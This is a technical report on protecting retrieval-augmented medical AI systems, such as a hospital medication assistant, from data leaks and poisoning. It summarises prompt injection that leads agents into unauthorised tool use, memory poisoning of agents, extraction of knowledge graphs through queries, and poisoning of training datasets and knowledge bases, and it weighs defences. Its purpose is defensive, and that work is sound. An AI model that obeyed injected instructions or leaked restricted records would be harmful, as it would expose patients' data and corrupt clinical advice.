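Embeddings are lists of numbers that search software computes from text to compare meanings. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that reconstruct the original data from embeddings, even though the numbers look unreadable. Embeddings therefore need the same access restrictions as the text.

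Access is harder to control for weights, because once a thousand notes have shaped a network, nobody can attach a separate permission to the influence of one note. Anyone who may query the network has some access to what it learned. Klisura and colleagues describe earlier attempts to train a separate set of add-on weights for each group of permissions and load only the sets that a user may use. These methods often assume clear boundaries between groups, and someone has to maintain all the sets. It would be simpler for the hospital to decide before training who will use the model, and to leave out notes that those people may not see.

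### Checking permission at every link

Some systems combine text search with a graph. The software first finds passages similar to the question, then looks up the entities those passages mention and follows links from those entities to further passages. Search software ranks passages by relevance and doesn't check permissions unless a designer adds a filter. According to Thornton, widely used frameworks apply that filter only to the first search.

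Suppose a doctor asks about a patient who takes warfarin. The search returns the patient's note, which the doctor may read. The note links to the entity warfarin, which links to the notes of every other patient who takes it. The software can then pass those notes to the language model, even though the doctor isn't allowed to open them.

Thornton measured how often this happened in three collections, without anyone planting documents in them.

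| Collection | Queries that retrieved forbidden items | Forbidden items per query, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic business documents from four organisations | 334 of 350 | 16.0 |
| Enron emails, divided among five departments | 139 of 200 | 7.1 |
| US company filings, divided among four industries | 17 of 200 | 0.4 |

Text search alone retrieved no forbidden items in any collection. With the graph, every leak followed two links, from a permitted passage to a shared entity and then to a forbidden passage. The shared entity could be a member of staff or a supplier, but in about half of the leaking queries on the synthetic documents it was something like a date or a sum of money that the extraction software had treated as an entity.

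Thornton also planted 9 to 20 passages designed to steer the search towards sensitive material. Every test query then leaked, retrieving about 20 forbidden items on average, hardly more than the 19 that suitably worded questions retrieved without any planting. Thornton set the access boundaries in the two real collections, and the company filings are public documents, so those results indicate how densely such material is linked. A hospital's leak rate could be very different.

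Applying the tenant-and-clearance condition to every item that the software reached through the graph stopped the leaks in all three collections and added no noticeable delay. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the filter removes exactly the items that the measurement counts as forbidden. Still, it shows that the labels already in the database are enough, provided they are correct and the software checks them after following links as well as before. Thornton warns that an uploader who could forge labels might bypass the filter, so the system should assign them itself.

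The filter removed the unlabelled entities along with the forbidden passages, which reduced the number of permitted items per query on the synthetic documents from 94 to 56. Thornton suggests a finer version, not yet tested, that would record which organisations' documents mention each entity. The software could then pass through any entity that appears in the user's own organisation's documents, and would check permission again at the next passage it reached.

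A hospital should add integrity levels to the same check. Otherwise the software could start from an approved triple about warfarin and follow two links to a proposed triple that nobody has reviewed.

### Why reading matters for integrity

A hospital has reason to restrict who reads its graph of drug interactions, even though the interactions are public, because an attacker who can read a store can write better forgeries for it. In the *RAG Safety* experiments, reading a knowledge graph let the attacker make false triples blend in with genuine ones. Tests by Chen, Wang and Zhang showed that knowing what users ask also helps an attacker, so the log of doctors' questions needs protection too.

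Even if downloads are blocked, someone can extract a graph's contents by asking enough questions. *GraphSteal* (2026) reports an attack that reconstructs a graph from a system's answers. In a test on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, the attack recovered 88% of the targeted information from one system, and 91% of what it extracted was correct. Liu, Zhang and Wang, in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that graph-based systems may leak less of the original text than ordinary RAG but are much more likely to reveal entities and relations, which an attacker needs to forge triples. They extracted more when they sent more queries and when the system retrieved more for each query, so limiting both would slow an attacker down.

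Secrecy makes errors harder to catch, because pharmacists who can look up a triple can also notice that it is wrong. It is also a partial defence, since the attackers in the *KEPo* study needed only the ability to publish text. A reasonable compromise is to let staff look up individual facts freely but restrict bulk exports and access to the question log.

### Agents that write to their own memory

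An agent with lasting memory writes to a store it later reads. Suppose the medication assistant saves a short record of each finished case. A doctor overrides the warfarin warning for a good reason, the assistant saves "aspirin accepted with warfarin", and it later retrieves that record for a patient to whom the reason does not apply. This can happen without an attacker. Xu and colleagues also list three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in an agent's memory to influence what it later retrieves, plans or does.

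An attacker who lacks write permission may be able to change stored facts through an agent that has it. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that instructions hidden in a retrieved document can lead an agent to use its tools without authorisation. Those tools can include one that saves facts, so a person who can only publish a web page could write to a hospital's store through the hospital's own agent.

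Biba's low-water-mark policy suits this problem. The assistant would begin a session at level 2 and drop to level 1 as soon as it read an outside text. It could then write only to level-1 stores. The MITRE report found the policy awkward, because a program could lose write access to its own work and could recover only by starting again. An agent whose sessions last a few minutes loses little by starting again, as long as the new session does not begin by loading level-1 memory.

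For the same reason, the hospital should keep what the assistant writes in a separate, less trusted area. The rule engine would not read this area, and the training software would not collect examples from it. A pharmacist would have to approve copying any entry from it to the drug graph, as with any other proposal. This takes up pharmacists' time and makes the system slower to learn from experience. The assistant still reads its own memory, so a planted record can still mislead it about that patient, but the separation keeps the record from affecting other patients, the rules and the next version of the network.

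### Enforcement by the database or by the model

A designer can have the database refuse forbidden requests, or can tell a language model the user's role and ask it to refuse them. Klisura and colleagues tested the second approach on Spider and BIRD, two public sets of databases and questions. They gave each database four roles with progressively less access. The model had to write a database query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise. In a two-step alternative, a model wrote the query and then a model checked it against the role's permissions.

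The table shows the percentage of forbidden requests that each design refused, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, separate check | BIRD, one step | BIRD, separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.8 | 86.2 | 76.2 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14-billion-parameter version) | 91.9 | 86.8 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 57.7 | 87.6 | 83.0 | 92.7 |
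| Mistral (7 billion) | 56.1 | 84.2 | 61.3 | 86.9 |

The separate check helped in seven of the eight comparisons but still let through between 5% and 16% of forbidden requests. It also refused people who had permission, and on BIRD these mistakes made up more than a fifth of its refusals. Longer and more complex policies made every design less reliable.

These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with honest users, but they may not resist attackers better. *LeakDojo* (2026) covers six extraction attacks on fourteen language models and reports that models better at following instructions tended to leak more. A likely reason is that they also follow the attacker's instructions better. The result is a correlation, but it gives a hospital little reason to expect more capable models to solve the problem by themselves.

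Klisura and colleagues identified forbidden requests with an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns in each query with the role's permissions. A database can make the same comparison before it runs a query, and the result doesn't depend on how the user words the request. The assistant should therefore query the database with the permissions of the doctor who is asking, so that forbidden items never reach the language model. The model can still be useful as a second layer of protection, for example by flagging a series of permitted questions that together look like an attempt to copy the graph.

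Klisura and colleagues tested only read access. The argument for enforcing permissions in the database is stronger for write access, because one wrongly permitted edit can affect every later user.

### What permissions cannot stop

Biba's model assumes that a program behaved properly to begin with and protects it from outside interference. The MITRE report leaves malicious or faulty programs to other methods. People with valid permissions present the same difficulty. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's model, points out that people must read a secret to leak it, but anyone who can write can introduce bad information without reading anything. A hospital can protect a secret from a dishonest employee by denying read access, but it cannot deny write access to an editor who needs it to do the job.

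Dividing duties forces a dishonest pharmacist to find an accomplice or steal a second account. It protects less against deception, though a second approval helps much more when the approver has to consult a different source. As a made-up example, suppose a reviewer misses a forged drug warning 20% of the time. Two reviewers who check independent sources would both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both consult the same forged leaflet, the figure could stay close to 20%.

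False material in a public source can enter the graph without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose an attacker publishes an invented revision to the advice on warfarin, and the drug vendor's staff believe it and include it in the weekly update. A hospital pharmacist finds the article, sees that it supports the change and approves it. The false triple then enters the graph through authorized accounts.

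## Recording provenance and detecting unauthorised changes

Permissions stop only changes made through the software that enforces them. An intruder with a stolen administrator password can edit the database files directly, and a faulty script can do the same by accident. To detect such a change, the hospital needs a reliable record of each store's contents at the time someone approved them. It also needs provenance, the record of where an item came from, who changed it and what the system derived from it.

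### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length, from one triple to a whole training set, into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always produces the same hash, but changing a single letter produces an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. The hospital can record a file's hash when a pharmacist approves it and compute the hash again later. If the two match, the file is the one the pharmacist approved.

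An intruder who can replace both the file and its recorded hash can defeat this check. Digital signatures prevent this. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key signed that hash. An intruder without the private key can compute a hash for the altered file but can't produce a valid signature for it.

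A valid signature shows which key was used to sign the data, but not who used it or whether the data is true. If a pharmacist believes a forged article about warfarin and signs the resulting triple, every later check of that signature will succeed.

### A Merkle tree for the drug graph

Signing every triple separately would not reveal deletions, because deleting a triple also removes its signature and leaves the other signatures valid. A signed hash of the whole graph would reveal that something had changed, but not what.

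A Merkle tree does both jobs. Software hashes each triple, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until a single hash, the root, remains. The hospital signs only the root.

The example below uses a toy hash function that a reader can check by hand. Each triple has an invented two-digit hash, and the hash of a pair (a, b) is the last two digits of 3a + 7b. An intruder changes "aspirin" to "vitamin C" in the second triple.

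| Item | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. (warfarin, is a kind of, anticoagulant) | 17 | 17 |
| 2. (warfarin, interacts with, aspirin) | 42 | 58 |
| 3. (aspirin, is a kind of, painkiller) | 63 | 63 |
| 4. (ibuprofen, is a kind of, painkiller) | 85 | 85 |
| Triples 1 and 2 | 3×17 + 7×42 = 345, so 45 | 3×17 + 7×58 = 457, so 57 |
| Triples 3 and 4 | 3×63 + 7×85 = 784, so 84 | 84 |
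| Root | 3×45 + 7×84 = 723, so 23 | 3×57 + 7×84 = 759, so 59 |

The new root, 59, does not match the signed root, 23. Software finds the altered triple by comparing the new tree with a saved copy of the old one, starting at the top. Triples 3 and 4 still give 84, so the change must be in triple 1 or 2, and one more comparison shows which. In a graph of a million triples, the search goes down only 20 levels.

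A computer that holds only the signed root can also check a single triple. For the warfarin and aspirin triple, it needs two other hashes, 17 and 84, to recompute the root. The software must put the triples in the same order before hashing them, or two identical graphs will have different roots.

### Provenance for triples, rules and training examples

A root hash can show that a triple changed, but not where the triple came from. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for that. It describes entities (items of data), activities (processes that use or produce them) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). The relations between them can themselves be triples. For an interaction that the extractor found in a drug leaflet, the record might include:

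- (triple 812, wasDerivedFrom, leaflet 12)
- (triple 812, wasGeneratedBy, extraction run 31)
- (extraction run 31, used, leaflet 12)
- (extraction run 31, wasAssociatedWith, extractor version 6)

An ordinary triple has no name that such statements could refer to. Named graphs solve this by adding a fourth element to each triple, the name of the group it belongs to. The hospital can then attach a source and an approval to the group. Giving every triple its own group would be most precise, but it would multiply the records, so a sensible compromise is to group triples that share a source and an approval. If two leaflets state the same interaction, the triple can belong to two groups and keep its support from one leaflet if the hospital withdraws the other.

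A rule's record should give its author, the reason for it, its approver, and the facts and codes it depends on. If the record for the amiodarone alert in Boston had listed the drug's code as an input, software could have flagged the rule on the day the code changed. A nightly comparison of each live rule's hash with its approved hash would have exposed the extra clauses in the same hospital's lead-screening rule by the next morning, even though the change was not logged.

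Training data needs a manifest that lists each example's hash, source, date and annotator. If software wrote a question from the drug graph, the manifest should also identify the triple, the graph version and the program. *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet from the US NSA, written with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises owners to sign the original data. Whoever revises the data later should sign the revision, and a lasting change to an example should be added as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. The sheet also recommends verifying the database's certificate before each training run and abandoning the run if the check fails.

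### One manifest for the whole release

Separate records for the graph, the rules, the training set and the model can all be valid while the assistant as a whole is broken. Suppose the vendor changes warfarin's code from 118 to 4406 (invented numbers), and the hospital updates its graph and rules to match. A server then restarts with last month's model, which still reports warfarin as 118. The rules look for 4406, find no patient taking it and give no warnings. Every store still passes its own check, because the old model's signature is also valid. An attacker could cause the same failure by restoring an old model, without forging anything.

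The hospital can prevent this with a release manifest, a signed document that lists the hashes of all the parts that belong together. The assistant starts only if everything it loads matches the same manifest. The table shows possible manifest fields with invented entries.

| Field | Example entry | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Release number and date | 148, 5 October 2026 | A return to an older release |
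| Hash of the previous manifest | e90b… | A missing or rewritten release |
| Drug graph | Version 52, root 4f7a… | Added, altered or deleted triples |
| Prescribing rules and code lists | Rules 31, codes 52, with hashes | Rules paired with the wrong codes |
| Training set | Version 9, root c215…, with questions from graph version 40 | Unreviewed examples; facts that the network learned and the graph has since dropped |
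| Extractor | Hashes of its program, weights and source texts | Triples from an unapproved extractor or text |
| Neural module | Hashes of the original weights and the file in use; conversion settings | A substituted or badly converted model |
| Prompt templates and search settings | Hash 81d3… | New instructions around an unchanged model |
| Rule engine | Version 7.2, hash 0ba6… | Altered software that applies sound rules wrongly |
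| Test results | 2,000 past orders, hash of the results | A combination that nobody tested |
| Signatures | Release manager, training engineer | A release that one person issued alone |

The release number helps only if the assistant records the last release it ran and rejects any earlier one. An old version that is deliberately restored should therefore get a new number and manifest.

The training set will often refer to a different version of the graph from the live one, because the graph changes weekly and the network perhaps a few times a year. The manifest allows this difference but requires the hospital to test the particular combination and sign for it. This weekly testing takes most of the effort. An urgent correction also needs a new manifest, so the hospital needs a test suite that runs in minutes.

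*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) proposes a similar manifest for language models converted to a smaller format. Their manifest covers the original weights, the conversion settings, the data used to tune the conversion, the software environment and other components such as templates. The assistant's manifest extends this idea to the knowledge base and the training set.

Prompt templates, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's question, are easy to overlook. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates that works when developers have signed only items such as the model's weights. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would block the attack, but this is rare on open model hubs because developers treat templates as text that anyone may adjust.

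A check at startup cannot detect later changes. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) points out that another program with access to the same storage could alter a model after it has passed the check. The hospital should make the live stores read-only between releases and repeat the comparison while the assistant is running.

### Data that changes after review

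Recording hashes of training data became a standard recommendation after research on large image datasets. Many of these datasets are too big or legally awkward to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years later.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between when maintainers list a dataset's image addresses and when a developer downloads the images. When a web domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put new images at the old addresses. The developer then trains on images that the maintainers never saw. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. For $1,000, an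 attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. Only two of the ten came with cryptographic hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two did not check them.

The researchers proposed that maintainers publish a hash of each image and that download software discard any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the datasets have since added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a check to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool, but users have to switch it on.

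Strict checking can discard much harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash. A hash that ignores small visual changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match it.

The hospital can avoid most of this loss by saving a copy of every leaflet and article when a pharmacist reviews it. The extractor would then read the saved copy instead of fetching the page again.

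Hashes can't protect against text that was already false when it was recorded. Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of all its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot software copies it. Volunteers may remove the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot, and everyone who downloads that snapshot gets the same false text with a matching hash. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if nothing, such as an account block, had stopped them. They suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release until moderators have had time to correct it.

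### What official guidance and law ask for

The 2025 sheet from the NSA and its partners adopts almost unchanged the remedy for image datasets, which is to publish hashes for downloaders to check. It also recommends a signed, append-only record of changes, where people can add entries but not remove them. It warns that provenance information attached to a file cannot by itself show that the content is true.

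The sheet covers data used to "train and operate" AI systems, which would include a knowledge base, though it doesn't mention knowledge bases. Its advice to track provenance applies to both uses of data, but its advice on signatures covers only training and other processes "that affect model parameters". A hospital could therefore follow the signature advice fully and leave its drug graph unsigned.

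In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, NIST recommends provenance records and integrity checks for training data, including hashes that the publisher provides and the downloader verifies. Unlike the NSA sheet, the taxonomy names "knowledge base poisoning" as an attack on retrieval systems. But the defences it lists for that group of attacks mostly concern the model and its input, such as filtering out instructions hidden in retrieved passages. They do not include hashes or provenance records for the knowledge base.

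Both documents are advisory, whereas Article 15 of the EU AI Act will bind providers of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against manipulation of the training data set and pre-trained components. The article does not mention knowledge bases or prescribe hashes or signatures.

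The general duty probably still covers a drug graph, because altering the graph alters the system's outputs. Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it says that attackers may exploit weaknesses in a system's "digital assets" as well as its training data.

Article 15 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The medication assistant would probably fall under the later date, since software that guides prescribing can count as a medical device. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them generally have to comply only if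 their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The duty could still change for medical products. A new paragraph, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 where a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Elsewhere in the amended Act, an annex on the bodies that will assess high-risk AI has one code for symbolic and knowledge-based systems and others for machine learning, but none for systems that combine them.

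### Signing in practice

Sigstore, a service released in 2021, has made signing much easier by letting developers use an existing account, such as one from GitHub or Google, instead of looking after a private key for years. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in its first 13 months. *Sentry* (2025) adapts Sigstore's format to authenticate datasets as well as models.

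Checking has not kept pace with signing. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue, but Kliukovkin found that verification during download is still manual. When a model is in ordinary cloud storage, the platforms he studied run whatever file is at the address without checking it. Checking need not slow delivery much. In his test, computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, although a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

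A signature on a model's original weights may not cover the file people use. Many people run a quantised version, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and a third party often does the conversion. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such files in August 2026. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and be sure of getting an identical file.

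A signature from the person who converted a file would not prove that the conversion was faithful, because a dishonest person could sign a backdoored file. The reliable test is to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai tried this with four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most popular format. After adding a missing compiler setting and, for some models, a missing list of how precisely to store each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

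Little information was missing, and a hospital that converts its own model can record it with almost no effort. An exact match still wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the original weights, because a faithful conversion would preserve it.

### Stolen keys, old data and lost records

Someone who steals a signing key can approve false data that passes every check. Sigstore reduces this risk by issuing short-lived certificates, but an attacker who takes over the signer's account can still obtain a new one. Sigstore also records signatures in a transparency log, which outsiders can inspect, so the hospital can check it for signatures that none of its staff made. The two signatures on the release manifest also limit what a thief can do with one account.

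Most hospitals would start with years of unsigned notes and triples. Hashing these records now captures their present state, including any earlier tampering, and a fresh signature could make them look more trustworthy than they are. Hospitals should label the records' history before the signing date as unverified and compare the records with old backups where they can. Carlini and colleagues did something similar for several image datasets, publishing hashes computed from copies close to the originals.

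An append-only record can also conflict with a duty to delete patients' data. The record should therefore hold hashes of clinical notes, not the notes. Someone could still recover a short note from its hash by hashing likely wordings until one matched. Adding a long random value to each note before hashing prevents this, provided the hospital stores the value separately and destroys it along with the note.

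Provenance is easily lost when data changes form. Exporting named graphs as plain triples drops the fourth element, which links each triple to its source. Software that turns triples into training questions also breaks this link unless it writes the triple's identifier into each question's record. Repeating the step can't always restore lost provenance, because extraction results can vary between runs. The hospital should save and hash the output of each run, and give any item without a source the lowest level of trust until someone finds one.

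## Checking new facts, rules and training examples before use

Admission checks are tests that a new fact, rule or training example must pass before the system may use it. The hospital needs them because hashes and signatures can show that a triple is the one a pharmacist approved, but don't help the pharmacist decide whether to approve it. Running the quick, exact tests first leaves fewer items for the slow, uncertain ones.

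| Test, in order | What it catches | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Missing fields, unknown codes, damaged files | Almost nothing | Anything well formed |
| Constraints | Values of the wrong type, missing or duplicate values | Seconds to hours for a whole graph; experts' time to write the constraints | False values of the right type |
| Logical consistency | Contradictions with definitions and existing facts | Slow on large graphs | False facts that contradict nothing on record |
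| Statistical oddity | Entries unlike the existing ones | Milliseconds per entry; many false alarms | Forgeries that resemble genuine entries |
| Independent corroboration | Claims that no second source supports | Seconds to minutes per entry | Errors that several sources copied from one another |
| Human review | Plausible statements that an expert knows to be wrong | Minutes of a pharmacist's time | Errors outside the reviewer's knowledge |

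The checks themselves also need testing. *Empty Intersection* (2026) describes a four-stage admission check applied to the records behind two decisions. The check refused 3,070 entries, but neither decision changed because the 32 records they relied on had all passed. All the refusals happened at the first stage, so they gave no information about whether the other three worked. A hospital can find out whether each stage of its own check works by submitting deliberate errors to a copy of its system, starting with errors in the facts that many warnings depend on.

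### Constraints and contradictions in a small drug graph

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is W3C's language for writing constraints on a graph. The official standard dates from 2017, and W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a draft of its successor. A shape combines a set of constraints with a description of the items they apply to. A shape for drugs might require each drug to have exactly one code, the code to contain only digits, and every value of "interacts with" to be a drug. Validation software then reports each failure with the item, value and constraint concerned.

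Logical consistency depends on axioms, which are general statements the hospital treats as always true. A program called a reasoner works out what follows from the axioms and the triples and looks for contradictions.

The four original triples in the Merkle tree example record only one interaction, between warfarin and aspirin. Suppose the graph also records which items are drugs and which are hospital wards, and has two axioms: if A interacts with B, then B interacts with A; and no drug can both interact with another and be suitable with it. Three new triples arrive, all false.

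| New triple | Type constraint | Axioms |
|---|---|---|
| (warfarin, interacts with, Ward 6) | Fails, because Ward 6 is not a drug | Not tested |
| (aspirin, is suitable with, warfarin) | Passes | Fails |
| (ibuprofen, is suitable with, warfarin) | Passes | Passes |

To check the aspirin triple, the reasoner starts from the stored fact that warfarin interacts with aspirin. It uses the first axiom to derive (aspirin, interacts with, warfarin), which contradicts the new triple under the second axiom. A simple search for conflicting triples about aspirin would have found nothing, because the graph stores the interaction only under warfarin.

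The ibuprofen triple is just as dangerous, since ibuprofen also raises the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin. But the graph has no triple about that pair, so the new triple doesn't contradict anything. The attackers in the *RAG Safety* experiments could add triples like this using only existing entities and relations. Constraints don't block them because the names and types are all valid, and a reasoner helps only if the graph already contains the opposing fact.

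Finding a contradiction doesn't show which statement is false. If the forged ibuprofen triple is already in the knowledge base when the vendor sends the true interaction, the reasoner will report a conflict. Software that automatically rejects the new triple would keep the forgery and block the correction. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that a reasoner can return the smallest set of axioms and triples that cannot all be true. A pharmacist should see that set and decide which statement to remove.

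Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Is SHACL Suitable for Data Quality Assessment?*, tried to express 69 published measures of data quality in SHACL's core language. The language could fully express checks that the items at each end of a relation have the right type. Of the five measures of semantic accuracy (whether facts match the real world), it could partly express two and could not express the other three. The researchers also had to assume that every item has a recorded type, because constraints aimed at a type skip any item without one. The hospital's format test should therefore reject items that have no recorded type.

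Facts can also be true without fitting the constraints. In one extract of NELL, a graph that software built from web pages, only 19% of the triples fit the graph's own schema, according to Hur, Janjua and Ahmed (2021) in *A Survey on State-of-the-art Techniques for Knowledge Graphs Construction and Challenges ahead*. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 26% of NELL's triples are false. The two figures may describe different extracts, but they suggest that many triples that broke the schema were true. Constraint violations are also too common to be a sign of attack. *xpSHACL* (2025) reports 145,910 violations in 416 of the 431 public ontologies tested.

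*Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes software that automates repairs by having a language model correct an extracted graph until SHACL validation finds no violations. In one case, the graph did not name the dataset used to train a model, and the language model added a name. The final validation report shows that the field has an acceptable value, but not that the value is correct. A hospital using this method should therefore treat each repair as a new, unapproved triple.

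Full validation can be slow. Cortés and colleagues needed between 40 seconds and 3 hours for three datasets, the largest a DrugBank graph of 3.6 million triples, though speed was not their goal. Figuera, Rohde and Vidal (2021) explain in *Trav-SHACL* that SHACL validation is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. It becomes manageable under certain restrictions, for example if no shape refers back to itself. In tests on graphs of up to 34 million triples, their software was up to 29 times as fast as an earlier program.

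Some researchers have trained neural networks to predict what a reasoner would conclude. According to Kekatos and colleagues, these networks are reported to be about ten times as fast as ordinary reasoners and to agree with them 95% of the time. They warn that "an approximate consistency check is not a certificate". If the 95% rate applied to each change in a weekly update of 1,000, the network would misjudge about 50 of them. An attacker could also search for changes that the network wrongly accepts. The fast check could give a pharmacist immediate feedback while editing, but an exact reasoner should still check every release.

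### Entries that look unusual

Statistical tests compare a new entry with those already in the store. For graphs, some methods look for entries that break existing patterns, and others compute a plausibility score from embeddings of the entities and relations. Such a test might catch the ibuprofen triple if most similar painkillers in the graph interact with warfarin, but it might also flag a true triple about a painkiller that doesn't.

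False alarms are a serious problem because forgeries are rare. Suppose 2 of 1,000 weekly changes are forged, and a test catches 90% of forgeries while flagging 5% of honest changes. Each week, the test would send the pharmacists about 50 honest changes and one or two forged ones. They could check that many, but they would soon expect every alarm to be false.

Attackers can also adapt to a filter. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined a filter on incoming documents with two later defences. Against a fixed attack on one set of questions, the combination cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. When the attacker adapted to the filter, all 500 test documents got past it and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. The paper also cites earlier tests in which filtering by perplexity did worse than chance, because the false passages were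 written by a language model and read more smoothly than genuine text.

### A detector tested on 60 battlefield rules

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) applied statistical tests to rules instead of documents. In the paper's simulation, a language model directed drones, ground vehicles and a robot guarding a set of gates. The model's knowledge base held 60 written rules, 20 each on workflow, rules of engagement and the machines' capabilities. For each order from an operator, the software fetched the three most similar rules and gave them to the model.

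The attacker could add rules but could not change existing ones or see the operators' orders. The researchers wrote 24 false rules, each worded to resemble many kinds of order. When they added one false rule to the 60 genuine ones, it reached the model's context (the text it works from) for 17 of 20 test orders. With five false rules, an average of 2.65 of the three fetched rules were false, and adding more made little difference.

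Their detector combines two tests. One is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the embeddings of the genuine rules and flags anything outside it. The other uses the three categories. For a rule r, the software finds the distance to the closest rule in each category, then computes

spread(r) = largest of the three distances − smallest of the three distances

A genuine workflow rule should be close to another workflow rule and far from the other categories, so its spread should be large. A false rule that borrows wording from all three categories is about equally far from each, so its spread is small. All the genuine rules had spreads above 0.20 and all the false ones had spreads below 0.15, and the researchers set the cut-off at 0.17. The software permanently deletes any rule that fails either test.

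Solanki and colleagues report that the detector caught all 24 false rules, flagged no genuine ones and kept every false rule out of the model's context, even when a quarter of the rules were false. It added about 7 milliseconds per mission. Of the five standard methods they compared it with, two caught none of the false rules and two caught 13. The fifth, a support vector machine, caught all 24 but also flagged one genuine rule.

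The attack result is believable but imprecise. With only 20 orders, a measured rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate of about 62% to 97%. The researchers also counted a mission as a failure whenever a false rule reached the context, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model obeyed the rule.

The evidence for the detector is much weaker. All 24 false rules came from one family of attacks, and the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing how those rules scored. They did not test an attacker who knew about the detector, and they list attacks that imitate a single category as future work. Such a rule could have a large spread. They expect the support vector machine to catch it, but their published settings suggest that this machine would flag nearly everything new. It measures the similarity of two rules as

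similarity = exp(−0.1 × squared distance)

Each embedding has 768 numbers, each scaled to a variance of about 1. The squared distance between two typical rules is therefore about 2 × 768 = 1,536, and their similarity is exp(−153.6), or practically zero. With these settings, the machine has in effect memorised the 60 rules, so a legitimate new rule appears as unusual as a forged one.

The study could not reveal this problem because it counted false alarms only among the 60 rules used to set up the detector. The spread test has a similar flaw. As published, the formula compares each genuine rule with a category that contains the rule itself, so its smallest distance is 0. A new rule is not yet in any category, so its smallest distance can be larger. If a genuine new rule were 0.08 from the closest workflow rule and 0.23 from the farthest category, its spread would be 0.15 (0.23 − 0.08), and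 the software would delete it.

The combined detector reportedly produces fewer false alarms than the support vector machine alone, which is also hard to explain. It flags whatever either test flags, so it must produce at least as many false alarms unless the researchers used different settings for the two comparisons.

A "judge" model scored the missions by looking for any rule in the context that was missing from a clean copy of the knowledge base. This is reasonable in an experiment, but a defender who has a clean copy can compare the files directly. A detector is useful only for new rules, which have no clean copy, and the study included no legitimate ones. A hospital can learn from the study that one added rule may affect most of a language model's answers, but it has no good reason to adopt the detector.

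### Many ordinary entries with one target

Tests that examine entries one at a time can miss entries that are harmful only in combination. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) studied a filter for document stores that rejects any document likely to appear in answers to an unusually large number of sample questions. The attacker instead added ten ordinary-looking documents relevant to one question. These filled all ten places in the search results, and the language model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targeted questions, compared with none when the planted documents were absent.

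They then added tests that compared the documents within a batch. An attacker who adapted to the tests still held an average of 4.5 of the ten places. When they rebuilt the system with each of five embedding models, the attacker held between 7.6 and 9.3. Stricter tests solved the problem only when they also rejected every honest single-topic batch.

Pathak and Sharma argue that this limit applies to a whole class of checks. For any check that uses only the embeddings of the new documents and a set of sample questions, they prove that

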